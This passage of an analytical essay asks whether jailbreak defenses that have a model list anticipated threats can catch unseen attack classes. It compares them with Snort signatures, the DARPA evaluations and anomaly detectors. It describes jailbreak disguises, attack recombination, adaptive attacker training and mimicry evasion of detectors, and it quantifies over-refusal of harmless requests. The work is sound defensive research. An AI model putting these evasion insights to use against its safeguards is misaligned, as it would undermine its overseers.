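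The hypothesis would be weakened if the earlier skills explained a group of later attacks no better than they explain ordinary harmless prompts. It would also be weakened if adding more old skills to the collection stopped improving the explanation of new attacks while a good part of them remained unexplained. Either result would be especially damaging if the poorly explained attacks were also the most successful, because a high average could then hide the cases defenders care about.

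Some evidence suggests a gap between old attacks and new ones. *Steering Beyond the Support*, which proposes a defense that adjusts a model's internal activity, argues that earlier defenses of this kind fail on real jailbreaks that fall outside their fixed training sets, as many do. These jailbreaks could still be recombinations of old skills, since a new mixture can also fall outside a training set, but the failures suggest that a defense trained on each skill may still miss a new combination.

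Forty skills give 9,880 combinations of three, so a list naming three of them would cover very little. But a list might match an attack by including only one of its skills. Suppose an attack uses three skills and a model's list includes each with probability 0.5, independently. The list then contains at least one of the skills 88 percent of the time and all three only 13 percent of the time. Whether recombination makes *c* large or small depends on whether recognizing one skill is enough to stop the whole attack.

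In an experiment by Shida and colleagues, a technique that gpt-oss-20b mostly resisted on its own often succeeded in combination with others. This suggests that listing individual techniques is sometimes not enough to defend against their combinations. The evidence is indirect, because the model had no list of threats to help it.

*Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) borrows the Good–Turing estimator from ecology to predict how often testing will reveal something new. If *n* tests have produced *f*₁ kinds of event that were seen exactly once, the chance that the next test reveals an unseen kind is roughly *f*₁/*n*. With 200 recorded attacks and ten classes that appeared only once, about 5 percent of further attacks should belong to new classes. For a list that included every recorded class, this figure would estimate 1 − *c*. However, the method assumes that the next attack comes from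 the same source as the earlier ones. An attacker who deliberately looks for something the defender hasn't recorded breaks that assumption, and the true figure could be far higher.

### Listing threats and searching for them

AI systems do find flaws that defenders don't know about. In November 2024, Google's security researchers reported that their AI agent, Big Sleep, had found a previously unknown memory flaw in SQLite, a widely used database engine. The developers fixed it before it reached an official release. But Big Sleep had a specific program to examine and could check a suspected flaw against it, whereas ASE never tries its scenarios out on the model it protects. Big Sleep's finding is therefore not evidence that a model can list unseen attacks before answering a chat message.

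Testing makes a large number of weak guesses useful. If each guess has a 1 percent chance of being a real, unknown flaw, three guesses have about a 3 percent chance of including at least one, while 500 have a more than 99 percent chance. But without a test, the 500 guesses are of little use, because nobody knows which five or so are real.

A model also can't easily pick out the good guesses by reading them. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, the best automated judge agreed with expert reviewers on which research ideas were strong 53.3 percent of the time, when guessing would give 50. The experts agreed with one another only 56.1 percent of the time. In *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, the scores human reviewers gave ideas before anyone carried them out were mostly only weakly correlated with the scores given afterward. The automated judges were 2024 models, and newer ones may judge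 better. Jailbreaks are also much easier to test than research proposals, which is a good reason to test them rather than judge them by reading.

*CART* (2026) describes a search of this kind for language models. One model writes a challenge, the target answers, and a third model judges the answer. Each result influences the next challenge. For every target with a baseline, the search found more failures than replaying a fixed set of starting prompts. The advantage was largest for agents, which can fail in their tool calls as well as in what they write. But more failures don't necessarily mean more attack classes, because a search that follows up its successes may find the same weakness many times.

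In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) trained one open model to attack another and rewarded it only for success, while the defending model also trained on the successful attacks. In three runs, the share of first attempts that beat the original defender rose from at most 4 percent to between 58 and 85 percent. Attacks written for the same harmful request also became more alike, with the average distance between them falling by 37 to 39 percent. Attacks framed as fiction or hypotheticals grew from 14 percent of the successes early in training to 63 percent at the end.

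The narrowing varied between runs. In two of them the attacks first became more varied, and in one run four families still had substantial shares at the end. The attacks also grew longer, and longer texts tend to score as more alike. Comparing attacks of similar length reduced the measured loss to between 28 and 32 percent. Tava used only one training setup, so the results don't show which part of it caused the decline. But a search that rewards only success will tend to repeat whatever works, so its success rate is a poor guide to how many classes it has covered.

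*AutoPI* (2026), a system that generates prompt injections, therefore reports coverage separately, as the share of known techniques that produced at least one successful attack. Because the system builds its attacks from the same list of techniques, a high score could be circular. *AutoPI* checks for this by comparing attackers at equal numbers of successes and by measuring the variety of the text without using the list. This is a sensible way to measure spread, but a count of known techniques can't include an attack class that is missing from the list.

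Measuring distance from known attacks doesn't solve the problem either. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) scores novelty by how far a generated attack lies from its starting prompts and from public benchmark patterns. An old trick in unusual words could therefore score higher than a new trick in familiar words. Maple and colleagues use only published techniques in the MLCommons benchmark, so a list of threats could match all eight of the benchmark's categories without anticipating any new attack.

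Researchers could measure *c* for unseen classes more directly by using older models. They could ask a model whose training ended in 2023 for many lists of possible attacks, then have people who don't know the study's purpose compare those lists with attack classes that first appeared later. They could then let the model search for attacks by testing its guesses on a target, and count how many of the later classes it found.

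## Signature matching against unseen intrusions

Computer security researchers have already tested old defenses against newer attacks, and the same kind of test would measure a language model's foresight. The defenses they tested were signature detectors, programs that compare activity with descriptions of known attacks. Like a model's list of threats, a set of signatures helps most when one of its entries matches the attack. Snort, a widely used open-source detector, monitors network traffic and raises an alert when any of it matches a rule.

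### How a Snort rule works

Computers send data over a network in small blocks called packets. *Writing Snort Rules*, by Snort's creator, Roesch, divides a rule for checking packets into a header and options. The header gives the action to take, the protocol, and the required source and destination addresses and ports. A port is a number that directs traffic to a particular program on a machine. The options contain the alert message and the conditions that the packet's contents must meet.

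Cisco Talos, the team that writes Snort's official rules, uses a rule for an email security program called SecurityGateway as a teaching example. The rule guards against a buffer overflow, in which input longer than the memory set aside for it spills into neighboring memory. An attacker can use the spill to crash a program or make it run the attacker's code. Snort raises an alert if a packet passes all of these checks:

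1. The packet comes from outside the network and goes to port 4000 on a machine inside it.
2. It belongs to an established connection and is on its way to the server.
3. It contains the text "username=", in capitals or lower case.
4. At least 450 more bytes follow that text.
5. Those 450 bytes contain no ampersand and no line break, either of which would end the username.

The alert does not depend on the sender's intent. An honest user with a 500-character username would trigger it, but an attacker who overflowed a different field would not.

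### Rules for a flaw and rules for an attack

The username rule doesn't check what the long username contains, so it can catch attacks written after the rule came out. An attacker can change the code inside the username, but overflowing the field still requires an overlong username.

The lecture slides *NIDS Monitoring* include a rule for an old flaw in Samba, a file-sharing program. The rule fires on one sequence of 12 bytes from a known exploit. If an attacker writes the same exploit with different instructions, the bytes change and the rule misses it, even though the flaw and the damage are the same. The slides also include a "vulnerability signature", which fires on requests for a certain type of web file when the packet carries more than 239 bytes of data. Attacks on the same flaw work for the same reason, so they belong to one attack class. A good vulnerability signature covers the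 whole class, whereas the Samba rule covers only one attack in its class.

Some rules come close to describing a type of programming mistake. Cisco Talos gives the example of a server that reserves as much memory as a packet's size field specifies, then copies in all the data that follows. A rule can compare the stated size with the data's actual size. But the rule's writer still has to know where a particular protocol puts the size field, so the rule won't automatically protect other programs with the same mistake.

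Broad rules also cause more false alarms. According to Cisco's *Detecting Zero-days with SnortML*, a white paper on a newer detection method, rule writers generally tailor a signature closely to known exploitation of a known flaw so that it rarely matches legitimate traffic. Such a narrow signature can miss new variants. Cisco Talos compares a precise rule for the exploit used by the Conficker worm with a deliberately broad rule for cross-site scripting, an attack that plants code in web pages. An alert from the Conficker rule almost certainly means an attack, while alerts from the broad rule are relatively likely to be false.

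Rules sometimes catch attacks on flaws that are discovered only later. Esler (2013), a member of Snort's rule team, reports in *Zero day attack protection*, a message to a Snort mailing list, that the team "quite often" encounters a vulnerability that an existing rule already covers. Esler later pointed to a zero-day flaw from 2013 as an example. One likely reason is that attackers reuse components. According to an article from USENIX, a computing association, zero-day exploits often include known payloads from known attack frameworks. A rule for the payload can then catch an exploit that the rule's writer had never seen. But these successes can't give a detection rate, because nobody counted the misses.

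### An old rule set against newer attacks

In *Signature Based Intrusion Detection for Zero-Day Attacks*, Holm (2014) tested the common but unvalidated claim that signature detectors cannot detect zero-day attacks at all. Holm ran 356 severe attacks against Snort with an old official rule set. Of these, 183 were newer than the rules and 173 were in principle known to the people who wrote them. Snort detected a mean of 17 percent of the newer attacks and 54 percent of the known ones.

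The common claim is therefore wrong, at least in its absolute form. If every attack counts equally, 17 percent is about 31 of the 183. But some of these detections are of little use. The newer attacks that Snort caught involved requests for files or commands known to be sensitive, contained long runs of do-nothing instructions that exploits often use as padding, or interacted with a login mechanism. Legitimate users log in too, so a rule that fires on logins may cause so many false alarms that an operator turns it off. And an attacker who knows that a rule matches a certain kind of padding can use something else.

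Holm examined how the detections arose, how prone the rules behind them were to false alarms, and how easily an attacker could evade those rules. On that basis, Holm conservatively estimated a detection rate of 8.2 percent for unseen attacks, or about 15 of 183. Holm adjusted only the rate for unseen attacks, so the unadjusted 17 percent is still the fair figure to compare with 54 percent.

The 54 percent is a practical ceiling, because it shows how well this detector did when its designers had the chance to prepare. Snort missed 46 percent of known attacks, so some of its misses on newer attacks must have causes other than novelty. Rule sets come with many rules turned off, partly to limit false alarms, and Snort can't read the contents of encrypted connections, which Holm's web attacks used. Rules also arrive late. In *Analysis of update delays in Signature-based Network Intrusion Detection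 Systems*, Gascon, Orfila and Blasco (2011) found a median delay of 146 days in their sample.

The newer attacks in Holm's study were unseen only in that they postdated the rules. Many probably exploited familiar kinds of mistakes in new places, so the detection rate for a wholly new attack class could well be below 17 percent.

### The DARPA evaluations

MIT's Lincoln Laboratory ran two earlier evaluations, each testing many detectors at once, for DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency. *Evaluating Intrusion Detection Systems*, by Lippmann, Fried and colleagues, describes the first, from 1998. Software imitated hundreds of users at a small Air Force base, and the laboratory launched more than 300 attacks of 38 types against the base's computers. Six research groups tuned their systems on seven weeks of traffic with labeled attacks, then had to find the attacks in two further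 weeks of unlabeled traffic, which included attack types that had not appeared in the first seven.

The evaluators used four categories of attack. Denial-of-service attacks disrupt a machine or service, and probes scan a network for weak points. In a remote-to-local attack, an outsider gains access to a machine. In a user-to-root attack, someone with an ordinary account gains full control. For each category, Lippmann and colleagues averaged the detection rates of the two best systems at ten false alarms a day. The average rate for old attacks was 63 to 93 percent, depending on the category. It was below 25 percent for new denial-of-service and remote-to-local attacks, but for new probes and user-to-root attacks it did not differ significantly from the rate for old ones.

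The new probes used the same network services as the old ones, so their detection is unsurprising. The new user-to-root attacks are more interesting because they exploited different weaknesses from the old ones. Many of them still ended as the old attacks had, with the attacker opening a command session with full control, and this was visible in the traffic.

The systems often missed attacks with unfamiliar traces, even conspicuous ones. Almost all of them missed an attack that sent roughly 10,000 identical emails to one user in a few seconds. The top three systems all completely missed the four attack types that the laboratory had invented for the evaluation, along with five of the 11 other new types. Small changes to old attacks sometimes prevented detection too. For example, some systems no longer detected an attack involving file downloads when the files were smaller.

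The best overall system used hand-written signatures and caught about 75 percent of the test attacks with fewer than two false alarms a day. The next best learned its rules from labeled traffic and caught 64 percent with 20 false alarms a day. Lippmann and colleagues concluded that neither hand-written signatures nor learned rules could detect new attacks with high accuracy.

The laboratory designed its second evaluation mainly to measure how well systems detected new attacks. Lippmann, Haines and colleagues report in *The 1999 DARPA Off-Line Intrusion Detection Evaluation* that eight groups took part and faced more than 200 attacks of 58 types. Again at ten false alarms a day, the best systems in each category caught an average of 72 percent of old attacks in their original form and 19 percent of new ones. The rate for new attacks was about a quarter of the rate for old ones, compared with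 just under a third in Holm's test.

Pooling the systems would have helped only to a limited extent. When Lippmann and colleagues took the best system for each attack type and ignored false alarms, that system still caught half of the attacks or fewer for 21 of the 58 types, and for ten types no system caught any. As in Holm's study, novelty explains only part of the failure, since four of those ten types were new, four were attacks that the laboratory had made stealthy, and two were old.

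In *Analysis and Results of the 1999 DARPA Off-Line Intrusion Detection Evaluation*, Lippmann, Haines and colleagues (2000) examined why the systems missed so many attacks. Some attacks had no rule written for them. Others used a network service that a detector didn't monitor, or didn't analyze in enough depth. Rules for probes often had a fixed speed threshold, so they missed slow scans. A lower threshold would have caught these scans but caused more false alarms.

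A signature is much easier to write once someone has described the attack. Missed attacks had often left evidence, but finding it required knowing what to look for. Many of the attacks on Windows NT, a system new to the evaluation, went undetected, but a later analysis found that rules written for the individual attacks could catch all but two of them, with far fewer than ten false alarms a day.

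The paper also explains how to predict some misses without running a test. An analyst works out where an attack leaves evidence, then checks whether the detector reads that data and extracts the relevant features. A detector that doesn't do both will miss the attack, and one that does may still miss it. The same check is useful for language models. A model that lists threats after reading only its user's request has no access to an instruction hidden in a web page it opens later.

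### Problems with the simulated traffic

The main criticism of the DARPA evaluations is that their normal traffic was simulated and may not have resembled real traffic. McHugh, in *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems*, found no published evidence that it would cause false alarms at the same rate. Real networks carry much malformed but harmless data, some of which looks like an attack, and McHugh found no indication that the simulation included it. The simulated traffic was also sparse. On four days that McHugh checked, it averaged between about 9 and 51 kilobits a second for a base that supposedly had hundreds of workstations, while a university building with about 100 workstations averaged about 500 kilobits a second. Staying below ten false alarms a day could be much harder on a busier network.

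McHugh also objected to the mix of attacks and the way they were categorized. The 1998 data contained 114 user-to-root attacks and only 64 probes, although probes were by far the most common in practice, so an overall detection rate would be a poor measure of performance in the field. The four categories also group attacks by the attacker's goal, so two denial-of-service attacks may look entirely different to a detector. Jailbreak classifications could have a similar problem, since attacks that work for the same reason may not share any feature that a defense can observe.

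Mahoney and Chan (2003), in *An Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory Evaluation Data*, showed that the simulation could be misleading. They built a deliberately crude detector that read one byte of each packet requesting a connection and raised an alarm if that byte's value had not appeared in training. When the byte came from the sender's address, the detector caught 79 of 177 attacks with 43 false alarms, which was competitive with the best systems of 1999. When they mixed in traffic from a real university server, it caught none. An unfamiliar address was a good sign of an attack in the simulation because the training traffic contained only 29 outside addresses. The real traffic they collected contained 24,924, and unfamiliar addresses were common in it.

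Tests of jailbreak detectors could have a similar weakness. If the attack prompts come from one collection and the harmless prompts from another, a detector might learn to tell the collections apart. It could then do well on a held-out attack family without having learned anything general about attacks.

The simulation's flaws make the false alarm figures hard to trust, and Lippmann and colleagues caution against interpreting those figures outside the test. The flaws cast less doubt on the finding that signatures miss new attacks. The artifact that Mahoney and Chan discovered makes new attacks easier to detect, so it can't explain why the systems missed them. Lippmann and colleagues also argue that the misses depend on the traces attacks leave and how detectors work, which have little to do with the background traffic. Holm's results, from a later set of attacks, support their argument.

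### Comparison with a model's imagined list

A language model's scenarios are general descriptions, so they should apply more broadly than byte patterns. The scenario "the user may be posing as a professional" covers any profession and any wording, and the model can recognize a paraphrase that nobody specified in advance. An attacker shouldn't be able to evade a list of such scenarios just by changing 12 bytes.

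Snort's rule writers can write an exact rule for a flaw because they can examine the faulty program and find out how long a username has to be to cause trouble. Nobody can yet give a comparable condition for when a model's refusal will fail. A model listing threats will therefore tend to describe the disguises that earlier attackers used, such as a false profession or a fictional story, rather than the underlying weakness. An attack that exploits the same weakness in a different disguise may not match anything on the list.

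The 1998 results suggest that a new jailbreak that relies on a false pretext would probably match an entry about false pretexts on such a list, even if it works for an unfamiliar reason. But if every entry describes some kind of deceptive story, nothing on the list would resemble an attack that uses no story and simply puts the request in a form the model never learned to refuse.

Snort's detection rates don't apply directly to models, because a model may still refuse an attack that its list misses, while Snort provides no protection when no rule matches. Holm's 17 percent is closer to an estimate of the share of attacks a model's list would cover than of the share the model would block. Even that comparison is rough, because Snort's rules predated the attacks, while a model using Adversarial Scenario Extrapolation reads the query before it writes its list. An attack can also influence a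 model's judgment about whether a scenario applies, whereas Snort applies its rules mechanically.

Holm's method applies to self-reflective defenses better than the numbers do. Suppose researchers tested a 2023 model's lists against later attack classes and 17 percent matched. They would need to check whether the matching entries also described harmless requests, and whether a small change to the attack would break the match. They would also need the match rate for classes known before 2023. If that rate were only 20 percent, the lists would be poor at describing attacks in general, and the novelty of the later classes would explain little of their low match rate.

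## Anomaly detection against unseen intrusions

An anomaly detector learns what normal activity looks like and flags departures from it. Because it needs no description of any attack, a new attack class should in principle be no harder to catch than an old one. The method goes back to Dorothy Denning's *An Intrusion-Detection Model* (1987). Denning assumed that exploiting a system's weaknesses involves using the system abnormally, so abnormal use can reveal an attack.

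Adversarial Scenario Extrapolation (ASE) relies on a similar idea, since it is meant to make a model careful with every query. Anomaly detection has a much longer record, and its main problem has been false alarms.

### How a detector decides

Take the number of failed logins on an account each day. In one of Denning's simpler models, the detector calculates the average *μ* and the standard deviation *σ*, a measure of spread, from past activity. It raises an alarm when a new value *x* lies more than *d* standard deviations from the average:

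|*x* − *μ*| > *dσ*

Whoever runs the detector chooses *d*. Suppose an account averages two failed logins a day with a standard deviation of one, and *d* is 4. The detector then raises an alarm only if there are at least seven failures in a day. A user who forgot a password over a vacation may well set it off, while an attacker who makes three guesses a day won't. A smaller *d* would catch the attacker but would also flag many more forgetful users.

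By Chebyshev's inequality, at most 1/*d*² of normal values can fall outside a limit of *d* standard deviations from the mean, whatever their distribution. For *d* = 4, that is at most one in 16. If the values follow a bell curve, the figure is about one in 16,000. An operator therefore has to measure the false alarm rate on real activity.

Later detectors combine many features, and some compare new activity with its nearest past examples instead of an average. All of them need an accurate picture of normal activity. Axelsson points out in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* that an attacker may be able to teach a detector that illegitimate activity is normal.

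### What learning is good at

In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson tried to explain why so few organizations used anomaly detectors, even though machine learning was succeeding elsewhere. They argued that machine learning is much better at finding things similar to what it has already seen than things that are not. A spam filter trains on both spam and ordinary mail, so a new message usually resembles one or the other. An anomaly detector trains only on normal activity and has to treat everything else as suspect. Sommer and Paxson concluded that anomaly detection is probably better suited to finding variations of known attacks than new ones, because developers can supply examples of known attacks.

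In *SAFE-NID*, Matejek, Gehani and colleagues (2025) trained neural networks to label network packets as benign or malicious, leaving out one category of attack at a time. The networks were more than 99 percent accurate on familiar traffic but correctly classified only about 1 percent of the attacks from categories they had not seen. The exceptions included some brute-force password attacks, which resemble one another so closely that removing one from the training data made no difference.

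Sommer and Paxson also stressed the consequences of errors. A bad product recommendation costs a shop almost nothing, whereas a false alarm takes up an analyst's time and a missed intrusion can do serious damage. A learning method that is good enough for recommendations may therefore be useless for security.

They also object that unusual activity is not necessarily malicious. A detector flags rare activity, but an operator needs to know whether it is an attack, and that can depend on local rules. File sharing may be normal at a university and forbidden at a bank. Rarity is no better a guide to malice in requests to a chatbot. A question about medieval poisons, written in a rare dialect, is very unusual but probably harmless. A request to write a polite letter from a bank is ordinary, even when the user plans to defraud someone with it.

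### The base-rate calculation

When attacks are rare, even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms. Axelsson introduces the problem with a medical test for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. The test is right for 99 percent of sick people and 99 percent of healthy ones. Among a million people, 99 of the 100 sick ones test positive, but so do 9,999 healthy ones. A person who tests positive therefore has only about a 1 percent chance of being sick.

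Write *I* for an intrusion and *A* for an alarm. Bayes' rule gives the probability that an alarm is real:

*P*(*I* | *A*) = *P*(*I*) × *P*(*A* | *I*) / [*P*(*I*) × *P*(*A* | *I*) + *P*(not *I*) × *P*(*A* | not *I*)]

*P*(*A* | *I*) is the detection rate and *P*(*A* | not *I*) is the false alarm rate. Axelsson applied the rule to an imaginary small network that produces a million log records a day and has two intrusions a day, each affecting ten records, so *P*(*I*) is 0.00002. If a detector caught every intrusion and had a false alarm rate of one in 100,000, about two-thirds of its alarms would be real. With a false alarm rate of one in 1,000, only about 2 percent would be. The detection rate matters much less. At the lower false alarm rate, reducing detection from 100 to 70 percent reduces the share of real alarms only from 66 to 58 percent.

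All the anomaly detection results that Axelsson plotted had false alarm rates at least ten times higher than this scenario allows. The results came from a single study and Axelsson's own figures were assumptions, so this was only a warning. Axelsson considered it unproven either that detectors could reach the standard or that they never could.

The same arithmetic applies to chat requests. Suppose one request in 10,000 is an attack, and a filter flags 90 percent of attacks and 1 percent of harmless requests. Out of a million requests, it flags 90 of the 100 attacks and 9,999 harmless requests, so fewer than 1 percent of the flagged requests are attacks.

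| Attacks detected | Harmless requests flagged | Share of flagged requests that are attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 0.9% |
| 100% | 1% | 1.0% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 8.3% |
| 90% | 0.01% | 47% |

If one attack in ten belongs to an unseen class, and the filter catches these as often as the rest, they make up only nine of the 10,089 flagged requests. A reviewer would have to read about 1,100 flagged requests to find one of them.

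Counting flags per account instead of judging each request alone can help, because attackers seldom try only once. If false alarms were independent, an honest user who sent 20 requests would have about a 0.1 percent chance of three or more flags, while someone who sent 20 attacks would almost certainly get at least three. But false alarms aren't independent, so a nurse who often asks about overdoses could be flagged repeatedly.

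A second check can also help if it makes different mistakes from the first. If the two had the same error rates and their mistakes were unrelated, requiring both checks to flag a request would raise the share of real attacks among flagged requests from 0.9 percent to 45 percent. Two checks by the same language model will probably share many mistakes, so the real gain should be smaller.

### A model that suspects everything

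In a chat service, a false alarm often leads the model to refuse a harmless request, and the user goes without help. At the rates above, a model that refused every flagged request would turn away 111 harmless requests for each attack it stopped.

A model told to suspect everything would probably raise most of its false alarms on harmless requests that resemble attacks. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* measures such false alarms using harmless prompts that contain alarming words, such as a shopkeeper's question about which shoplifting methods to look out for. SelfDefend, a defense that uses a language model to judge whether a request is harmful, caught 99 percent of the attacks in the test. It flagged 4 percent of ordinary harmless prompts but 55 percent of those with alarming words. Adding prompts of the second kind, labeled as harmless,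 to its training data reduced the 55 percent to 26 percent.

Even if only one harmless request in 100 contained alarming language, a 55 percent error rate on those requests would produce about 5,500 false alarms per million harmless requests. A false alarm rate measured on everyday requests is little help in estimating that number.

ASE makes each mistake less harmful, because the model can answer carefully instead of refusing, as in the lost phone example. I think this is an advantage over a filter that can only block or allow. But a careful answer can stop an attack only by leaving out what the attacker wants, and then honest users don't get it either.

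### Training on artificial anomalies

Fan, Miller and colleagues tried something close to ASE's imagined threats in *Using Artificial Anomalies to Detect Unknown and Known Network Intrusions* (2001). They wanted to detect new attacks with a standard rule-learning program. Such a program learns to separate the classes in its training data, so it has nothing to separate if all the examples are normal. They therefore generated artificial anomalies to use as a second class.

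Each invented record was a copy of a real one with a single feature changed. Suppose the feature is the network service, and 1,000 normal connections use the most common service while only ten use a rare one. The difference is 990, so the algorithm copies 990 randomly chosen records and changes the service in each copy to a value other than the rare one or the record's own. These anomalies, none of which use the rare service, lead the program to write specific rules for the few normal connections that do. Without the anomalies, it might cover those connections and their neighbors with one overly general rule.

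Fan and colleagues trained one detector only on normal connections and these artificial anomalies, then tested it on 22 classes of intrusion from the 1998 DARPA data. It flagged connections from 17 classes (77 percent), and at least half of the connections from 13 classes (59 percent). The paper's abstract overstates this result as more than 50 percent accuracy on over 77 percent of the classes. The detector caught every connection from some classes, including password guessing, but only 1.34 percent of probing connections, possibly because a single probe can look much like an ordinary connection.

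The detector also caught 94 percent of all intrusive connections, but this figure mostly reflects a few denial-of-service attacks that generate enormous numbers of connections.

Fan and colleagues report a false alarm figure of 2.02 percent, which is the share of flagged connections that were normal. That share depends on how common attacks are, and about four-fifths of the connections in this dataset are attacks. If the test portion had the same mix, the detector must have flagged roughly 8 percent of normal connections. At that rate, on a network where one connection in 10,000 was an attack, only about 0.1 percent of alarms would be real.

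In a second set of experiments, Fan and colleagues added real attacks to the training data one group at a time and kept testing on the classes still withheld. Over twelve steps, the detector caught at least half the connections in 92 of 122 cases, though many cases are the same class counted at several steps. Its detection rate for withheld probes rose from 1 to 33 percent after the first group was added. Sommer and Paxson's argument implies some gain, since knowing real attacks helps a learner find similar ones. But the gains weren't reliable. For withheld attacks by outsiders trying to gain access, the detection rate swung between 100 and 17 percent from one step to the next and was zero in the last two steps.

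Fan and colleagues created these artificial anomalies without trying to guess what an attacker would do. The anomalies helped by marking the edge of normal activity. It is hard to see how the same method would work for chat requests. Fan and colleagues assumed that their training data represented normal activity well enough for a slightly altered example to count as abnormal. A slightly altered chat request is usually still harmless, as when "find my lost phone" becomes "find my lost dog".

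### Tests on other unseen intrusions

Anomaly detectors do better when normal activity is narrow. Rieck and Laskov (2007), in *Language Models for Detection of Unknown Attacks in Network Traffic*, studied only web, file-transfer and email connections. Their "language models", much simpler than today's, broke the contents of each connection into short sequences of bytes and compared connections by the sequences they shared. A connection unlike its nearest neighbors received a high anomaly score. Without any labeled attacks, the system caught more than 80 percent of recent attacks with no false alarms.

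This is a strong counterexample to the view that anomaly detection can't find new attacks. But it doesn't settle the base-rate problem, because each test sample contained only 1,000 connections, and 2 to 14 percent of them were attacks. Finding no false alarms among about 900 normal connections is compatible with a true false-alarm rate as high as one in 300. The researchers averaged over 30 samples, which should narrow the range, but Axelsson's scenario required a rate of one in 100,000.

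In *Unsupervised Anomaly Detectors to Detect Intrusions in the Current Threat Landscape*, Zoppi, Ceccarelli and colleagues (2020) ran 17 detectors that needed no labeled attacks on 11 datasets. The detectors scored about the same on a broad mixture of unknown attacks as on single attacks, which supports the idea that they don't depend on knowing the attack. But worms, botnets and fuzzing, which bombards a program with malformed input, were harder to detect than web attacks or denial of service. Zoppi and colleagues attribute this to the unstable, distributed or hard-to-repeat behavior of those attacks.

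Matejek and colleagues added an anomaly detector to the networks that had failed on withheld attacks. Their "safeguard" learns which patterns of internal activity are typical when a network correctly handles benign packets, and which are typical for known attacks. It marks a new packet as novel if the network labels the packet benign but the network's internal activity doesn't resemble the typical benign patterns.

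The safeguard's AUROC on withheld categories was above 0.97, which means a randomly chosen novel packet had a more than 97 percent chance of getting a higher novelty score than a randomly chosen familiar one. Guessing would give 50 percent. The safeguard was also a clear improvement on networks that detected 1 percent of the new attacks.

Even so, an AUROC of 0.97 can leave an operator with mostly false alarms. If both sets of scores followed bell curves of equal width, the safeguard would catch about 63 percent of novel packets at a false alarm rate of 1 percent. These tests had between 600 and 2,000 familiar packets for every novel one. At 1,000 to one, about 6 percent of the flagged packets would be novel.

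Some novel packets would also be harmless. Matejek and colleagues want the safeguard to detect gradual changes in normal traffic as well, such as the rise in encrypted pages from about 30 percent of web page loads in early 2015 to 60 percent in mid-2017. An operator can't tell from a flag alone whether the cause is an attack or a new web standard, which is the gap Sommer and Paxson described.

Matejek and colleagues discuss weaknesses in both datasets behind these results. The data come from small simulated networks in which the attacking machines have fixed addresses, so a model could learn the addresses instead of the attacks. In one dataset, only two attack packets use UDP, a common protocol that many real attacks rely on. Matejek and colleagues removed addresses and protocols from the input, but removing every such clue is difficult. For example, they kept a feature for ports 443 and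 444, and in the other dataset every packet on those ports is an attack. This affects only a few hundred packets, too few to explain the results.

The attack categories are also loosely defined. One dataset has categories called "Exploits" and "Generic", which don't group attacks by why they work, so a withheld category may share a mechanism with one left in the training data. Mahoney and Chan showed that the 1999 DARPA traffic also contained artifacts that could give attacks away.

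None of these tests involves an attacker who tries to look normal. Wagner and Soto showed in *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems* (2002) that a sophisticated attacker can disguise an intrusion as normal activity, and they broke a published detector this way. Denning's assumption therefore holds only for attackers who can't or don't imitate normal use. Matejek and colleagues explicitly exclude attackers who know about the safeguard.

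### Jailbreak detectors built without jailbreaks

The simplest anomaly detector for jailbreaks measures how surprising a prompt is to a language model. If the prompt has *n* tokens, the short pieces of text that a model processes, its perplexity is

exp(−(1/*n*) Σᵢ log *p*(*t*ᵢ | earlier tokens))

where *p*(*t*ᵢ | earlier tokens) is the probability the model gave to token *i*. If every token had a probability of one in 50, the perplexity would be 50. A perplexity filter blocks prompts above a threshold, which a developer can set using harmless prompts alone. Some versions do train on jailbreaks, and the comparison of detectors in *Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* lists a perplexity detector of that kind.

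Perplexity filters measure how unusual a request's wording is, which has little to do with whether the request is harmful. They work against automated attacks that add strings of apparent gibberish to a request. But an attack in fluent prose, such as a fictional story, is unlikely to score high, and attackers can also search for strings that read more naturally. A harmless prompt full of computer code or misspellings may score very high.

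Manifold Trajectory Kinetics (MTK), from June 2026, instead examines the model's internal representations of a prompt. A language model processes a prompt through a series of layers, each of which produces a new numerical representation of it. The developer first stores the representations of 800 harmless prompts and 800 plainly harmful ones, none of them jailbreaks. At each layer, MTK then ranks all 1,600 by their distance from a new prompt and records the ranks of the nearest harmless ones.

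For a harmless prompt, other harmless prompts should rank near the top at every layer. A jailbreak combines a harmful request with wording that disguises it, so it tends to lie closer to the harmful prompts at some layers and move toward the harmless ones in later layers. MTK learns the usual sequence of ranks from harmless prompts and flags sequences that depart from it.

MTK averaged an AUROC of 0.94 across ten jailbreak methods on Llama 2 7B, with little variation between methods. In one test it detected 95 percent of attacks while flagging 5 percent of ordinary harmless prompts and 2 percent of harmless prompts that sound alarming. The low rate on alarming prompts may be partly because they made up a quarter of the harmless prompts in the reference set. MTK also worked fairly well when the researchers designed attacks against it, detecting 76 percent on Llama 2 and 85 percent on Vicuna.

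MTK's consistent results across ten methods are encouraging because it had no examples of any of these methods. But its designers knew about them, and the harmful reference prompts help considerably. MTK can detect a disguised request partly because it has examples of undisguised harm. This is closer to recognizing familiar harms than to detecting that something is unusual. I expect it to do worse on a kind of harm that none of the 800 prompts resembles.

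The tests used four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, all released in 2023 or 2024. These models are small and old by current standards, and larger models that reason before answering may process jailbreaks differently. MTK also needs access to a model's internal representations, so only someone who runs the model can use it.

A false alarm rate of 5 percent is far too high for a filter that blocks requests. If one request in 10,000 were an attack, MTK would flag 95 attacks and about 50,000 harmless requests out of every million requests, so roughly one flagged request in 530 would be an attack. A developer could choose a stricter threshold, but MTK would then miss more attacks.

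Prompt injection would probably be even harder for MTK to detect, because an injected instruction to forward an email might fall among the harmless prompts at every layer.

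## Judging the answer instead of predicting the attack

An attacker can disguise a request for help with a fraud in many ways, but the answers that would help have much more in common than the requests do. A defense that judges the answer may therefore stop a kind of attack nobody has seen. It only has to recognize a harmful answer, so it doesn't need a list of threats or a description of normal requests. In an early version, *LLM Self Defense* (2023), a model examines text that a model has already written. Later versions check an answer while the model is still writing it.

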